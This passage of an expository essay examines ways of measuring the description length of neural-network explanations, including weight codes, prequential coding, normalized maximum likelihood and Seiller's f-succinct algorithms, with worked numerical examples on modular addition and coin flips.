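The hand-built and trained networks were scored with the same code for weights that Abudy and colleagues used, in which 2/5 takes 13 bits. Including prediction error, the hand-built network scored about 3,920 bits, and the lowest score near the trained network was about 5,880. Both networks have the same layout and number of weights, so the bits needed to explain how an LSTM works cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Nearly all of the 1,960-bit gap comes from the values of the weights.

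A different code can reverse this result. A common alternative penalises the squares of the weights, which amounts to giving small weights short codewords. At the lowest penalty tested, the hand-built network scored about 37,200 and the trained one about 42, because the hand-built network uses large weights such as 127. Lan and colleagues object that a very small number can still contain a lot of information. That is a good reason to prefer their code, but they also designed the hand-built network to suit it, choosing 127 over 128 to save bits. This choice saves only about 32 bits across the 16 large weights in the memory cell, so it doesn't explain the hand-built network's advantage under their code.

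Unequal effort in shortening the explanations doesn't cancel either. The hand-built network that Abudy and colleagues used for nested sums takes 967 bits, but their search found one of 431 bits that predicts about equally well. A rival network of 600 bits would be shorter than the hand-built one but longer than the one the search found. Comparisons between explanations have the same problem, since a published length is only the shortest that anyone has found so far.

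Donoway and colleagues use subtraction to measure what a network learns, without writing an explanation. They add up the bits needed to send each training answer just before the network first trains on it, and subtract the bits the finished network would need to send the same number of new answers.

For example, suppose a network trains on 1,000 sums modulo 59. It assigns equal probability to all 59 answers the first time it sees each sum, but by the end of training it puts 99% probability on every correct answer. The difference is 5,883 − 15 = 5,868 bits. If the answers are random instead, encoding each unseen answer with the finished network still takes about 5.88 bits, and the difference is close to zero.

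This separates learning a rule from memorising answers, but 5,868 bits is not the length of the rule, which takes 72 bits in Python with an end marker. A network that learned the same rule from fewer examples would get a smaller figure. The figure also depends on the starting network, the training algorithm and the order of the examples. Whoever makes the measurement has to choose these, and together they serve as a description language.

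### Compare growth

The interpreter's length also cancels when we measure how much an explanation grows as it covers more inputs. Going from addition modulo 59 to addition modulo 113 adds about 66,600 bits to the lookup table but only 8 to the Python rule. If we use the shortest programs in two universal languages, the growth can still differ between the languages by up to the sum of the translation constants, but this difference matters less as the modulus increases. Measuring growth requires networks of several sizes, so a single trained network is not enough.

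Comparing how fast description lengths grow does not give results that hold across restricted languages, because the gap between a function's lengths in two such languages can grow without limit. As inputs are added, the description of parity grows exponentially as a list of if-then rules but stays at one term as a sum of Fourier characters, and the reverse is true for AND.

### Minimise the worst-case regret

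Statisticians have a method that avoids deciding which hypotheses deserve short codewords. They start with a class of models, such as all coins with any bias towards heads. Each model gives every possible set of data a probability. The *regret* of a code is the number of bits it uses beyond those needed by the best model in the class, chosen after seeing the data:

regret(x) = L(x) − [−log₂ (highest probability that any model in the class gives to x)].

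No code has zero regret for all data, because the highest probabilities that any model in the class assigns to each possible dataset add up to more than 1. *Normalised maximum likelihood* (NML) divides each one by their sum. Here is the calculation for two flips of a coin with unknown bias.

| Result | Highest probability from any coin | Divided by the total, 2.5 | Length in bits | Regret in bits |
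|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 1 | 0.4 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Two tails | 1 | 0.4 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Heads, then tails | 0.25 | 0.1 | 3.32 | 1.32 |
| Tails, then heads | 0.25 | 0.1 | 3.32 | 1.32 |

NML has the same regret for every result. Any other code has to give at least one result a lower probability than NML does, so its regret for that result is higher. NML therefore has the smallest worst-case regret, as Shtarkov proved in 1987. Jorma Rissanen, who founded the minimum description length approach, adopted NML in 1996.

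For ten coin flips, the regret of the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) code is 2.22 bits. A sequence with nine heads takes 6.91 bits, compared with 10 bits if we assume a fair coin, so the biased-coin class gives the shorter description. A sequence with five heads takes 12.22 bits, so the fair coin gives the shorter one. These figures are the same whether we describe a coin by its probability of heads or by its odds. Grünwald concludes that for a finite number of classes for which NML exists, nothing about the code is arbitrary.

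We still have to choose the class of models, and the code length depends on that choice. Grünwald points out that we could replace the biased coins with a class whose one adjustable number is the probability that a flip repeats the one before. Ten flips that alternate between heads and tails take 12.22 bits with the biased coins but only 3.16 with this class. Someone who has already seen the data could choose a class containing only a fair coin and a model that always produces the observed flips. Under NML, those flips then take just one bit, however irregular they are.

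For modular addition, one possible class contains all rules of the form ka + lb + m modulo 59, where k, l and m are whole numbers from 0 to 58. Each of these 205,379 rules produces one table with certainty, and NML gives each table log₂ 205,379 = 17.6 bits. If the class instead contains every possible table, addition takes 20,477 bits, the same as any other table. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) describes the general pattern, in which the extra length is zero for a class with one model and increases as we add more.

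NML doesn't exist for some classes. If the data can be any number and the models are bell curves with an unknown centre, the total that NML divides by is infinite. Limiting the range of centres makes it finite, but Grünwald and Roos object that it is unclear where to put the limits. They prefer a *luckiness function*, which favours some models over others in advance. The user has to choose this function, and that choice reintroduces a preference among hypotheses.

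### Require an explanation shorter than the program

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares an algorithm with the program that carries it out, not with a table of outputs. The paper defines an algorithm as a finite diagram of states joined by labelled arrows. A program *implements* the algorithm if we can get the program by replacing each arrow with a smaller program. For example, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers has an arrow for "take the remainder", which one program may replace with repeated subtraction and another with a different method.

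Under this definition, a full list of a network's matrix operations would count as an algorithm, although it explains very little. Seiller therefore adds a condition on size. Given a function f for which f(n)/n approaches zero as n grows, a program of size n has an *f-succinct* algorithm if it implements some algorithm of size at most f(n).

A network with 10,000 weights of 8 bits each takes 80,000 bits. If f(n) is the square root of n, the algorithm can take at most about 280 bits. If f(n) is n/log₂ n, it can take about 4,900. A 600-bit algorithm is therefore too long under the first choice of f but short enough under the second. Seiller deliberately leaves this choice open, so the result for a single network means little unless someone fixes f beforehand.

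Seiller also states that the proportion of programs of size n with an f-succinct algorithm tends to zero as n grows. If each algorithm leads to only one program, this follows from a counting argument. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of 80,000 bits but fewer than 2²⁸⁴ algorithms that meet the square-root limit, so almost no program can have such an algorithm.

The definition, however, allows one algorithm to lead to many programs. We may replace an arrow with any program, and the size of that program doesn't count towards the algorithm. For example, we can replace the only arrow in a diagram, labelled "compute the answer", with the entire network. The network then implements an algorithm of a few bits. With the square-root limit, every large enough network passes the test this way, including one that has memorised a random table. Seiller's stricter version requires each label to name an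 operation from a stated data structure, but we can choose a data structure that includes the whole computation as one operation.

Seiller supplies the missing condition when connecting succinctness to Kolmogorov complexity, by assuming a "fixed implementation procedure" that turns the algorithm into the program. This condition makes the counting argument work and rules out the single-arrow trick. But fixing the procedure means choosing which operations may label an arrow and which program each label stands for, which are the primitives of a description language and their definitions. Someone who chooses the procedure after seeing the network can therefore still make "compute the answer" a single step.
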